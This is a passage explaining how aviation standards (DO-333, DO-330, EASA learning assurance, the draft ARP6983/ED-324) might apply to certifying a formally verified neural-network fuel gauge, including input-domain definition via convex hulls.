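DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows formal analysis to replace some tests if the method is sound and its assumptions are justified. DO-330, a stand-alone document, covers *tool qualification*, the evidence that a development or verification tool works as intended. An engineer who relies on a solver's answer without checking it has to qualify the solver, which would be difficult for a large commercial optimisation program. A checkable proof, as described earlier, would shift most of the qualification work to a small checking program.

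### Guidance for systems that learn

EASA's AI concept paper adds *learning assurance*, a process that covers the data and training as well as the code. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* describes the process as W-shaped. Ordinary development follows a V, down from requirements to code and up again through testing. The W has a second V for learning, so engineers verify the trained network before they implement it, then verify the implementation. EASA proposed rules on AI in 2025.

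SAE and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aerospace standards, set up a joint committee to develop an industry standard with the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. Cofer outlined the draft, then called AS6983, in May 2023. It had four stages, and a verified bound would contribute mainly to the second:

| Stage in the 2023 draft | Evidence required | What a verified error bound adds |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Complete and representative data for the operating domain | Nothing directly, but the proof needs the same domain |
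| Verification of the trained model | Good behaviour between, around and beyond the training points | An error limit for every state in X |
| Implementation | Ordinary software verification | Nothing directly |
| Integration | The properties still hold on the target hardware | An error limit on the device, if the proof covers its arithmetic |

The operating domain is hard to define when a network's inputs are related. In *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial Neural Networks in Aerospace*, Cong Liu, who also works at Collins, criticises the common practice of giving each input its own range, because a verifier then finds counterexamples that no aircraft could produce. Liu proposes using the *convex hull* of the data instead, which is the smallest region without dents that contains all the points.

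This helps less when a tank's probes fill one after the other. Suppose two probes stand at different heights in a level tank, and the upper one starts to fill only when the lower one is full. As the tank fills, the pair of readings moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). A separate range for each probe allows the whole square. The convex hull removes half of the square but keeps a triangle of mostly impossible readings, such as (0.6, 0.3). A forward model restricts the readings to the two line segments, apart from noise.

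### Where a neural fuel gauge might start

Cofer proposed two ways to begin using neural networks on aircraft. The first is to use them only for functions whose failure has minor effects, and to test them as black boxes. The second is to allow them in even the most critical functions, but only if they are simple and take a few numerical sensor inputs with known limits, which rules out networks that process images. The developer would need a complete learning assurance process and a justification that the network has no unintended behaviour. Formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense data could provide this justification.

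Cofer lists fuel measurement among the possible applications of machine learning in aviation. The gauge that Sidrane and colleagues verified has twelve numerical inputs, so it seems to fit the second option well. Zakrzewski's method might fit too, since Cofer's list of techniques includes using the network's gradients to limit its output between training points. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, by Arthur Clavière of Collins, also proposes formal bounds on a network's error for unseen inputs, in place of statistical bounds that hold only with a stated confidence.

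These are proposals, and neither ForMuLA nor Cofer's presentation reports a neural estimator that a regulator has approved for use in flight. The FAA's guidance leaves room for one, because it describes acceptable methods and the agency will consider others. The FAA advises manufacturers to agree on the method with the agency early. For a neural fuel gauge, that agreement would have to settle the permitted over-reading at each fuel level, the states and noise the proof must cover, and the evidence that the tank model is correct.
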